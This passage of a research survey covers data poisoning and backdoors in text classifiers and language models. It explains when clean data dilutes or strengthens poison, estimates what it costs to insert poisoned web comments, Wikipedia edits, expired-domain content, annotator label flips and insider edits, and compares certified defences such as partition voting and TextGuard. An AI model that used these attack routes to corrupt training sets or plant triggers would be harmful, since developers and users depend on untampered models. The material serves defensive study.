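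A learner designed to treat unfamiliar strings as irrelevant would not need clean examples of the trigger. It could classify the rest of the text, and the number of poisoned examples it tolerates could again grow with the dataset. The two explanations therefore overlap, since ordinary training fails partly because it lacks this assumption.

If this is right, attacks on a real product name or film title should require more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, as the earlier calculation for a single trigger word also implies. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, because they used triggers that almost never appear in clean text. The evidence for a fixed count is therefore much stronger for invented triggers than for phrases that appear in ordinary text.

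### When clean data dilutes the poison

The number of clean examples per feature also matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, analyse a regression model in which each training example provides evidence about only one feature. They compare two situations:

- **Clean data are scarce.** Each feature has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can dominate any feature it reaches. The poison share ε determines how many features the attacker spoils.
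- **Clean data are ample.** Each feature has many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The share then determines how far the attacker shifts every feature, and the damage grows with the square of that shift.

If the defender limits the influence of any one example to τ, the damage from poison is proportional to ετ² when clean data are scarce and to (ετ)² when they are ample. A tighter limit restrains the attacker but also discards information from rare, extreme clean examples. Halder and colleagues work out the best compromise, which depends on a number q that is lower when extreme values are more common. The total damage is then proportional to

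- ε^(q/(q+2)) when clean data are scarce
- ε^(2−2/q) when clean data are ample

With q = 2, these are the square root of ε and ε. Reducing the poison share by a factor of 100 would therefore reduce the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Dilution reduces the damage in both cases, but much more once the learner has plenty of clean evidence about each feature.

Halder and colleagues also pretrained language models with different poison shares, and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the share. They trained the models on equal amounts of text, so a higher share also meant a higher count, and we cannot tell from these runs which one mattered. They also have not established the assumptions that link their simple model to real language models. They did not study backdoors, but an invented trigger resembles the extreme case of scarcity, in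 which a feature has no clean examples.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also help a model learn to respond to the trigger. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, one copy of the language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, generated 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name "Michael". The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without that name to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

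In the poisoned examples, the task (writing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the examples don't show which of them goes with German. The researchers suggest that regularisation favours the task, because it is the larger feature and takes a smaller change in the weights. Clean lists without the name show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the trigger.

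They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. In this formula, q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly regularisation resists blaming the task and the trigger. The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which gives:

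| Clean examples | 5,000 poisoned, same task | 500 poisoned, same task | 5,000 poisoned, unrelated clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 18% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 24% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 25% | 3% |

As clean examples of the same task accumulate, the last term in the formula shrinks towards zero, so the result comes to depend only on the number of poisoned examples, whatever their share. A fixed count could also arise this way, although the formula ignores some details of real training. In the experiments, the effect weakened again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In the largest GPT-3.5 datasets, Souly and colleagues' poison was sparser than this and still worked, perhaps because their examples showed the German answers directly.

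The effect also appeared in an image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. That share rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. On images of 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked, with or without the extra clean images, so these only helped the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had not poisoned. An ordinary backdoor, in which the poisoned examples resemble the texts the attacker later wants misclassified, may therefore gain little from clean data.

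Clean data has also weakened attacks in some experiments. *Homeopathic Learning* cites Rando and Tramèr (2023), who studied poisoning of the human preference ratings that developers use to train language models. Poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request.

The type of clean data in a dataset may matter more than the amount. Correctly labelled texts that contain the targeted phrase directly counteract the poison, but the dataset's owner can add them only if they know the phrase. Adding more text of the same kind without the phrase reduces general damage, but does little against an invented trigger and occasionally strengthens it. The added text also makes suspicious data harder to test, because a model trained only on the suspicious examples might show no sign of a backdoor that would appear after training on the full dataset.

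## What does it cost in practice to get examples into a training set?

Most poisoning experiments start with the poisoned examples already in the training set. A real attacker has to get them there, and usually has to submit more than the attack needs, because platforms and data pipelines discard some. A rough formula for the total cost is

cost = access + price per attempt × (examples needed / survival rate) + chance of detection × loss if detected

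Access covers one-off expenses, such as a bribe. The survival rate is the share of submitted examples that reach training. The main routes differ in what the attacker controls and in what stands in the way:

| Route | Text | Label | Timing | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and reviews | Yes | Only where a rating serves as the label | Yes | Moderation, limits on accounts |
| User feedback, such as spam reports | Only if the attacker also sends the messages | Yes | Yes | Caps on each user's influence |
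| Web pages that others scrape | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Text extraction, quality filters |
| Paid annotation | No | Yes | Rarely | Other annotators' labels |
| Insider access to a fine-tuning set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audits, personal risk |

### Public posts and reviews

Posting is free, and volunteers can post a lot. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience with abuse, describes how 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. They wanted to lower the app's ranking, not to poison a classifier, but anyone who later trained a sentiment classifier on reviews from that campaign would have collected many false labels.

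Platforms limit how much each account or IP address can post, and show CAPTCHAs to frequent posters. According to Bursztein, these limits are a major reason for the active black market in accounts and IP addresses. Attackers can also pay people to post. *Man vs. Machine* studied workers whom crowdsourcing sites recruited for malicious campaigns on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Such workers can get past a CAPTCHA, but standard machine-learning detectors identified them with 95% to 99% accuracy until they changed their behaviour.

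Even if a post stays up, the owner's processing may remove or change it. Most of the attacks on Enron and IMDB skip this stage because the researchers insert word counts that are already computed and labeled. Newell and colleagues included it in their experiments on sentiment classifiers, which suggest that ordinary processing makes an attack harder to design but doesn't prevent it.

An attacker can reduce the risk of rejection by reusing text the owner has already accepted. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, tried to get particular misogynistic comments past a moderation classifier. They looked for "opponents", existing training examples that push the classifier away from the correct verdict on the target comment. They then added copies or paraphrases of these examples to the training set.

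The attack needs no trigger phrase and very little writing. On two datasets, Enneifer and colleagues found that a small fraction of poisoned examples could change the verdict on a target comment, with almost no effect on other comments. The attack also transferred between models, so an attacker may not need the moderator's classifier to choose the examples. Finding opponents requires access to the training data or something similar, which is easier to get for a public dataset than for a company's private one. Removing duplicates would stop unchanged copies but probably not paraphrases.

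### User feedback

Spam filters that learn from user reports let users set the labels. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These are among the few documented attempts to poison a deployed text classifier, but Bursztein does not report how much they changed the filter or how many reports they involved.

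The spammers could choose both the text and the label of their messages, by sending spam to accounts they controlled and then reporting it as legitimate. The attackers in the SpamBayes experiments could not choose the label, because their messages were always labeled as spam.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's later examples less weight. With a cap, an attacker needs more accounts to contribute more examples. Suppose a filter trains on ten million reports and accepts at most ten from each account. An indiscriminate attack that poisons 3% of the reports needs 300,000 of them, and therefore 30,000 accounts. A backdoor that takes 50 examples needs only five accounts, so the cap hardly affects it.

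The other two recommendations are to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and to require the new one to classify a curated "golden" set correctly before launch. Both checks should catch a large general shift in predictions, but would probably miss a backdoor unless its trigger appeared in the traffic or the curated set.

Chatbots that retrain on their conversations offer a similar route. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after only 16 hours online because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) treat Tay as a real indiscriminate attack, probably carried out by hand. They note that the incident revealed little about how the training went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate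 a poison count.

In laboratory experiments, Weeks and colleagues replaced the human trolls with automated agents built on language models. The agents controlled only one side of some of the conversations, but they needed no supervision and could inject high levels of toxicity. Backdoors were harder to plant than they are in classifiers. The researchers also found that attackers could use standard methods for disguising text to evade filters that remove toxic text before training. The filters' designers knew what kind of toxic language to expect, which a real defender might not.

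### Buying old web addresses

The best-known dollar estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large datasets of captioned images contain only the captions and the images' web addresses, so each user has to download the images. When a domain that hosts an image expires, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied.

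For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, 0.01% is roughly 41,000 images, each costing no more than 0.15 cents. But the attacker controls only the images, because the captions are fixed in the published list. To get images with suitable captions, the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 and poisoned 1,000 images, or up to a dollar each. They swapped the images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, which misclassified the chosen target image 60% of the time. In this case, the lack of control over labels made a useful example several hundred times as expensive as an arbitrary one.

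The researchers bought some expired domains to count downloads, but they served no images from them. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found no malicious case. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Owners can block this route by publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each original file and rejecting any file that does not match. But this also rejects harmless files that have changed. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

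A text dataset published as a list of web addresses would have the same weakness, but the price per example could be quite different because it depends on how many examples each expired domain hosts.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Pois­oning a training set through Wikipedia depends more on timing than on money. Developers train on snapshots of the site, and editors usually revert vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. However, Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month by going through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits the article just before then can get the text into the snapshot even if an editor removes it an hour later.

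The researchers estimated from 18 months of past edits and reversions, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attack well below these figures, but a targeted attack needs far fewer articles. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections made in the meantime would remove much of the attacker's advantage, because editors in their data reverted half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

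### Comments on other people's pages

Posting comments on ordinary websites requires no money or precise timing, but most of the comments never reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured the losses at each step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through an open pipeline for preparing language-model training data.

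| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes quality filters | 47.1% |
| **All steps** | **about 0.13%** |

Poisoned comments had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their natural comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Removing duplicate documents did not affect whether pages survived either.

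At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The attacker would only have to post about 6,300 comments, because a program can skip pages without a comment section.

That figure is probably too low for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. Their documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments for the required 8,400 or so to survive. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds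 of false or slanted claims survived.

The table doesn't show every obstacle. Some sites screen out bots in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters. The researchers ran copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, on their own machines. With the default settings, they could post comments without logging in.

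Paying to place text online does not always get it into a training set. Graf and colleagues also considered advertisements, which anyone with money can use to put text on thousands of pages. But the archived pages used for the dataset contain only empty slots where the advertisements would load.

Comments that reach the training set may still have little effect on the finished model. In one experiment, text favouring one company over a competitor made up 0.001% of the training tokens. This poison raised the rate at which a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred that company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After further training to follow instructions, the difference from a clean model was only 2.3 percentage points.

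### Annotators and insiders

Unlike commenters, paid annotators choose labels for text that someone else supplies. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes label flipping as an attack that requires direct access to the training labels. For most labelled datasets, the attacker needs to work as an annotator or influence someone who does, though star ratings and spam reports are exceptions.

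An annotator also sees only part of the data, so one who wants to change how the classifier labels texts about a particular product may have to wait for texts that mention it. If a company collects three labels for each text and keeps the majority, one dishonest annotator can change the result only where the other two disagree.

An insider who can edit a fine-tuning set has none of these limits. The insider can write the text, choose the label and add the examples after the last filter has run, so almost all of them survive. Controlling the order of training also helps, because Souly and colleagues found that enough clean data after the poison could nearly erase a backdoor. *Man vs. Machine* describes tampering with the training set by administrators as a powerful attack, while ordinary workers could only change their own behaviour to avoid detection. There seems to be no published estimate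 of the cost of insider access, which presumably depends on the person and the company.

### The fewest changes for a fixed result

Experiments usually fix the attacker's budget, meaning the number of poisoned examples, and look for the most damage. An attacker with a definite aim would instead choose a result and look for the fewest examples that would achieve it. If an optimal attack always does more damage with a larger budget, both results can be read from the same curve of damage against budget. For example, if 750 poisoned reviews can add at most 11 points of error and fewer cannot add as much, an attacker who wants to add 11 points needs 750 reviews. This minimum is easier to compare with the cost of access, because it is the number of examples that the attacker has to pay for.

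Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied this problem for preference data, where annotators see two answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The attacker is an annotator who can reverse choices but not change the answers. The attacker wants to produce a particular reward model with as few reversals as possible.

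Savings are possible because different sets of reversals can have exactly the same effect. Suppose an honest annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The training loss on this choice is ln(1 + e^(−d)). Reversing the choice makes it ln(1 + e^d), which adds d to the loss. If scores are weighted sums of features, d is the weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' features. The total effect of an attack therefore depends only on the sum of these feature differences over all the reversed pairs.

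In a hypothetical example, the only feature is the number of apologies in an answer, and annotators preferred the answer with more apologies in each of four pairs. The answers differ by three apologies in the first pair and by one in each of the others. Reversing the first choice has the same effect on training as reversing the other three combined, so the attacker can make one reversal instead of three.

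With many features, the attacker's problem is to

minimise Σ|zᵢ| subject to Σ zᵢ·xᵢ = T

Here xᵢ is the list of feature differences for pair i, zᵢ is the change to its label, and T is the total that an existing attack produces. Kusaka and colleagues allow fractional labels, which makes the problem a linear program that standard software can solve. They then round the result.

There is one equation for each feature and one unknown for each pair. When pairs greatly outnumber features, the equations usually have many solutions, and the attacker can choose the one with the lowest cost. When features outnumber pairs, there may be only one solution. Adding features to a given set never lowers the minimum cost, because the attacker here has to reproduce one exact reward model and each extra feature is another condition to meet. That requirement is why the result doesn't contradict the advice to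 use fewer features against poisoning.

Kusaka and colleagues started from an attack that reverses 5% of choices to make language models write longer answers:

| Dataset | Pairs | Reversals in the original attack | Reversals after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | about 3,700 | about 3,200–3,400 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | about 8,000 | about 5,600–6,400 |

These are reductions of 8% to 13% and 20% to 30%, depending on the model. On a third dataset, which had only 3,820 pairs and at least 3,072 features, the method produced no reduction.

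Some of the savings weakened the attack. On HH-RLHF, the smallest model's answers grew by 55% under the original attack and by 27% under the cheaper one. The cheaper attack also had smaller effects on the two larger models, but those differences were within the experimental noise. The theory didn't guarantee that the two attacks would match exactly, because it assumes fixed features and these experiments trained the whole language model.

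The method also assumes the attacker knows all the labels and can change any of them. A real annotator handles only some of the pairs, and the most useful ones may be assigned to someone else. Even the reduced attack on HH-RLHF needs thousands of reversals, which is a lot for one person to make unnoticed. A more realistic version would assign each reversal a difficulty, very high for pairs the attacker can't reach, and minimize the total. The problem would still be a linear program, but its solution might use more reversals.

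### Detection risk and the price of access

Using fewer poisoned examples also makes an attack less likely to be detected. Suppose each example has a 0.1% chance of exposing the attack, independently of the others. The attack then has a 95% chance of going undetected with 50 examples, 74% with 300, and 5% with 3,000. In practice, detections are not independent, because an investigator who finds one poisoned example can search for others like it.

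The consequences of detection depend on how the attacker gets examples into the training set. A moderator who removes one poisoned comment may never notice the rest, and the commenter loses a disposable account. An insider can lose their job or face prosecution over a single suspicious edit.

The attack that needs the fewest examples can therefore cost the most. Correctly labelled backdoor examples are typically less effective than mislabelled ones, so suppose an attack on a moderation classifier takes 300 mislabelled comments or 3,000 correctly labelled ones. The attacker can bribe an insider to add the first kind, or post the second kind publicly and let the owner label them. With invented prices, the formula gives:

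| | Insider, wrong labels | Public comments, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 300 | 3,000 |
| Access | $10,000 | $0 |
| Survival rate | 100% | 50% |
| Price per attempt | $0 | $0.20 |
| Chance of detection × loss | 5% × $100,000 | 50% × $500 |
| **Expected cost** | **$15,000** | **$1,450** |

The public route needs ten times as many examples as the insider route but costs about a tenth as much. For an indiscriminate attack on a training set of ten million comments, the public route could become the more expensive one. Poisoning 3% of the set would take 300,000 comments, which would cost $120,000 to post at the same price and survival rate. The insider's bribe might stay the same, but an edit of that size would be much harder to hide.

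## What protection can training methods guarantee, and at what loss of accuracy?

Even after an attacker pays to get examples into a training set, their effect depends on how the owner trains the classifier. Some training methods provide a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker poisons at most a stated number of training examples. The proof holds regardless of what the examples look like or how much the attacker knows. But certificates for text classifiers cover only small numbers of poisoned examples, and covering more reduces accuracy.

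### Voting among separate classifiers

The best-known method is partition voting, or Deep Partition Aggregation, which was mentioned earlier with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The owner splits the training set, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. A hash function turns each example into a number that determines which part it goes into, so adding one example does not move any of the others.

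Suppose an owner splits 25,000 reviews into 50 parts of 500, and the classifiers vote 40 to 10 that a new review is favourable. Each inserted example enters one part and can change at most one vote. After 14 changed votes, the result is still 26 to 24. A fifteenth makes it a tie, so the verdict is safe against 14 inserted examples if ties go to "unfavourable". In general, the certified number is

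(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote of 50 to 0 becomes a tie after 25 changes, so no verdict can have a certificate above about 25.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states the theorem for removals as well as insertions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and inserting another. The theorem also applies to data that may already contain poison. If models trained on such data vote 40–10, removing any 14 examples would not change the verdict.

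A certificate of 14 covers the cheapest published backdoor, which took ten examples, but not the more typical ones that take about 50. It is far below the 750 examples of a 3% attack on IMDB. Using more parts raises the number but leaves each classifier with less to learn from:

| Parts | Reviews per part | Certified number, 80–20 vote | Certified number, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 2 | 4 |
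| 50 | 500 | 14 | 24 |
| 100 | 250 | 29 | 49 |
| 500 | 50 | 149 | 249 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 749 | 1,249 |

The last rows are unrealistic because classifiers trained on ten reviews each would rarely reach an 80–20 majority. As the parts get smaller, the classifiers first lose information about rare words. A word that appears in 0.1% of reviews occurs in about 25 of the full 25,000, but many parts of 500 reviews do not contain it.

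Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network chose the correct class for 52.5% of test images, compared with 35.9% for a vote among three networks trained on separate parts of the data and 18.3% for a vote among 16. When the correct class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 92.7% with three networks and 83.2% with 16. Most text classifiers have only a few classes, so they should lose less accuracy than the networks that had to choose the exact class. Wang and Feizi also found that voting adds little accuracy when the individual classifiers are accurate, so an owner can estimate the loss beforehand by training one classifier on a small fraction of the data.

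Real attacks often need many more poisoned examples than the certificate covers, because one example rarely changes a classifier's vote. In one test, Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger. The backdoor worked 67% of the time on a single network and 0.35% of the time on a 16-part vote, whose certificate could cover at most 8 examples. When the same number of images carried a large, obvious trigger, the backdoor worked 99% of the time with or without the vote.

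The difference probably comes from the number of poisoned examples in each part. Splitting the data spreads the poisoned examples across the parts without changing their proportion, and backdoors depend mainly on their number. If a backdoor takes 50 poisoned examples to work on one classifier, an attacker might need about 2,500 when the data is split into 50 parts.

### Partition voting on text

Gupta and Krishna tested partition voting on BERT classifiers, along with a variant that is cheaper to run. In the variant, the separate classifiers relabel the whole training set, and the owner trains one final classifier on the shares of votes that each text received. The results against mislabelled examples with a rare trigger word were:

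| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No defence | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | 5 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 88.3 | 13.6 |
| MNLI | No defence | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| MNLI | 2 | 83.8 | 81.1 |
| MNLI | 20 | 79.5 | 10.0 |
| Enron | No defence | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Enron | 5 | 98.1 | 65.6 |
| Enron | 100 | 96.7 | 11.8 |

With 100 parts, the backdoor on SST-2 hardly works. The attack success rate is 13.6%, close to what normal mistakes would produce, since the classifier gets about 12% of ordinary texts wrong. Using 100 parts lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points on SST-2 and 2.7 on Enron.

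These success rates were measured and are not guaranteed, because the certificate covers the vote itself and not a final classifier that imitates the voters. The attacks also used only as much poison as they need against an undefended classifier, and Gupta and Krishna did not test whether more poison would make them effective again.

The variant saves time only when classifying new texts. On SST-2, ordinary training took 1.5 hours, compared with 8.3 hours for five parts and 13.2 for 20. For images, Wang and Feizi made training faster than for a single full-sized network by using narrower networks for smaller parts. That is harder with a pretrained model such as BERT, which comes in fixed sizes.

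### TextGuard: splitting the words instead

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence whose guarantee does not depend on the number of poisoned examples. The defence uses a hash function to split the words of every text into groups, and trains one classifier on each group. The same word always goes to the same classifier, so a one-word trigger can corrupt only one of them, even if it appears in thousands of training texts. The defence also sorts the words within each group into a standard order, so that an attacker cannot use word order as the trigger.

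The certificate uses the same formula as partition voting, but the limit it gives is on the number of different trigger words. For example, if seven classifiers vote 6 to 1, a trigger of one or two different words cannot change the predicted label.

Using more groups protects against longer triggers, but each classifier then receives less of the text. Sentences in Pei and colleagues' version of SST-2 average 19 words, so with seven groups each classifier receives fewer than three words on average. Pei and colleagues also describe a more accurate version that keeps the word order and gives each classifier the whole test text, but this version loses the guarantee.

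Pei and colleagues compared TextGuard's certificates with those of methods that split or sample whole texts. With 1% of the data poisoned, the other methods already gave no meaningful guarantee. The reason is clear on SST-2, where 1% of their 6,920 training texts is about 69. To certify a prediction against that many insertions, partition voting would need at least 138 parts of about 50 sentences each, and the vote would have to be nearly unanimous.

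In an experiment on SST-2 with correctly labelled poisoned examples, TextGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 17.5%, while all five competing defences left it above 90%. Pei and colleagues also report that TextGuard remained effective against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

The guarantee covers what the trigger adds, but not the harm from wrong labels on the poisoned texts, which affects every group. It also does not cover indiscriminate attacks. A trigger such as a biblical writing style can involve far more words than any realistic certificate allows.

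### Bagging and random noise

Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set and lets them vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved how much poison such a vote can tolerate. If the training set has n examples, each sample has k, and the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by g, the verdict is safe against any number r of insertions for which

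(1 + r/n)^k < 1 + g

With 25,000 reviews, samples of 500 and an 80–20 vote, r can be up to 23, compared with 14 for partition voting with parts of the same size. The figure of 23 assumes that the owner knows the vote shares exactly. Jia and colleagues instead estimate them from 1,000 classifiers and allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong.

Larger samples make the classifiers more accurate but are more likely to contain poison. On MNIST, with samples of 100 images, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples, or 0.17% of the training set. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificates cover that many poisoned examples, so accuracy on clean data must be at least as high. Ordinary networks classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

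Randomised smoothing also uses a vote, but each classifier trains on the full dataset after the owner has flipped some labels at random. A few flips by an attacker then change the overall distribution of labels only slightly, which limits how much they can change the vote. The existing smoothing method for label flips works only with linear classifiers, as Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

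Smoothing does much worse when the attacker can change inputs as well as labels. On MNIST 1–7, Jia and colleagues tested a version that randomly flips both pixels and labels. Its certified accuracy against 50 poisoned examples was zero, compared with 96.95% for bagging, although they chose settings that gave both methods similar accuracy without poison. One reason is that replacing an image can change 784 pixels and a label, and the smoothing certificate counts each change separately. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) extends smoothing to backdoors in language models, an area the paper describes as relatively unexplored.

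Certificates for models that generate text also cover only small poisoning budgets so far. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that over 90% of outputs were provably safe from a specified harmful change at a poisoning budget of 9.

### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Standard partition voting assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with the number of flipped labels that each classifier can withstand. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, and changing any one of the eight votes takes 30 flipped labels. The attacker must change three votes to force a tie, which takes 90 flips, but the standard certificate guarantees safety against only two flips.

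Researchers can calculate exactly how many label flips would change a prediction for very wide, strongly regularised networks, because such a network's score is a sum with one term for each training example. Each term is the example's label, +1 or −1, times its similarity to the test example. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the score is 9. Flipping the label behind a term of 3 lowers the score by 6, so the attacker needs two flips to make the score negative and change the prediction. The best attack is always to flip the labels with the largest supporting terms first.

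One defense splits the training set into parts, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Using many parts is not always necessary, and can even weaken the guarantee when the individual classifiers are already robust. On CIFAR-10, voting with 10 parts certified at least half of the correctly classified images against 219 flipped labels, but with 1,000 parts the figure fell to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. A single network trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set certified some images against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the set.

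These certificates protect against dishonest annotators but not against attackers who can insert or rewrite examples. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) warns that such guarantees may be incomplete for real ones. The strong regularisation also lowers accuracy somewhat, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the results as competitive.

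For text, the closest figures to a guarantee are the bounds Gupta and colleagues calculated on the number of label flips needed to attack a linear classifier. With bag-of-words features on SST, the proven minimum averaged about one label, while the upper bound was about a quarter of the labels. Both bounds assume that the classifier fits every label in the altered training set, so neither is a certificate for a classifier trained in the usual way. Many of the flips counted in the upper bound may only remove mistakes that ordinary training would have tolerated.

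### Limiting each example's influence

An owner who does not need a proof can limit poisoning more easily. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a training method designed to protect the privacy of individual examples. At each step, the method calculates how much each example would change the weights, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. A poisoned text tends to produce a large change because its label differs from the model's prediction, so the limit should affect it more than most clean texts.

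Xu and colleagues poisoned less than 0.5% of three datasets and trained three types of classifier on each. In six of the nine combinations, the defence cut the attack's success rate to below 5% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, the success rate fell from 94.9% to 0.8% and accuracy fell by 0.5%.

The defence was less effective for BERT. Even with both the limit and the noise, the attacks succeeded 31% to 45% of the time. Training also took about 2.2 times as long. The method can in principle provide certificates, but when Jia and colleagues calculated them on MNIST 1–7, the certified accuracy against 50 poisoned examples was again zero.

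Stopping training early is simpler. Wallace and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary film reviews rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the "James Bond" attack kept climbing gradually. Ending training before accuracy peaks therefore gives moderate protection with a small loss of accuracy. Choosing when to stop is difficult, because an owner who does not know about the attack cannot measure its progress.

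An owner who wants to drop high-loss examples also has to do it early. In the earlier example with a nonsense trigger word, a mislabelled review has a logistic loss of 2.1 before the classifier learns the trigger. After training on 34 such reviews, the loss is 0.13, about the same as for a typical honest review. However, many honest but difficult reviews also have a high loss early in training. Jia and colleagues describe a more thorough method that chooses a fixed number of examples and the classifier together to minimise the loss, but they note that it cannot certify any individual prediction.

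### Searching for the poison

People can also rank the training texts by perplexity and inspect the most suspicious ones. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, finding 90% of the concealed poison this way required inspecting a large part of the training set.

The method did little better with a simple rare-word trigger. Gupta and Krishna ranked the 60,614 training texts of SST-2 and found only three poisoned texts among the top 100. Finding 80% of the poisoned texts took about 20,000 inspections, which would take 56 hours at ten seconds per text. For a trigger made of varying numbers in brackets, they estimate 35,000 to 40,000 inspections.

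A tool called ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable. Against a single-word trigger on SST-2, it reduced the attack's success rate to 28.3%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 59.5%. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), ONION would hardly work against trigger sentences written by a language model to fit their context.

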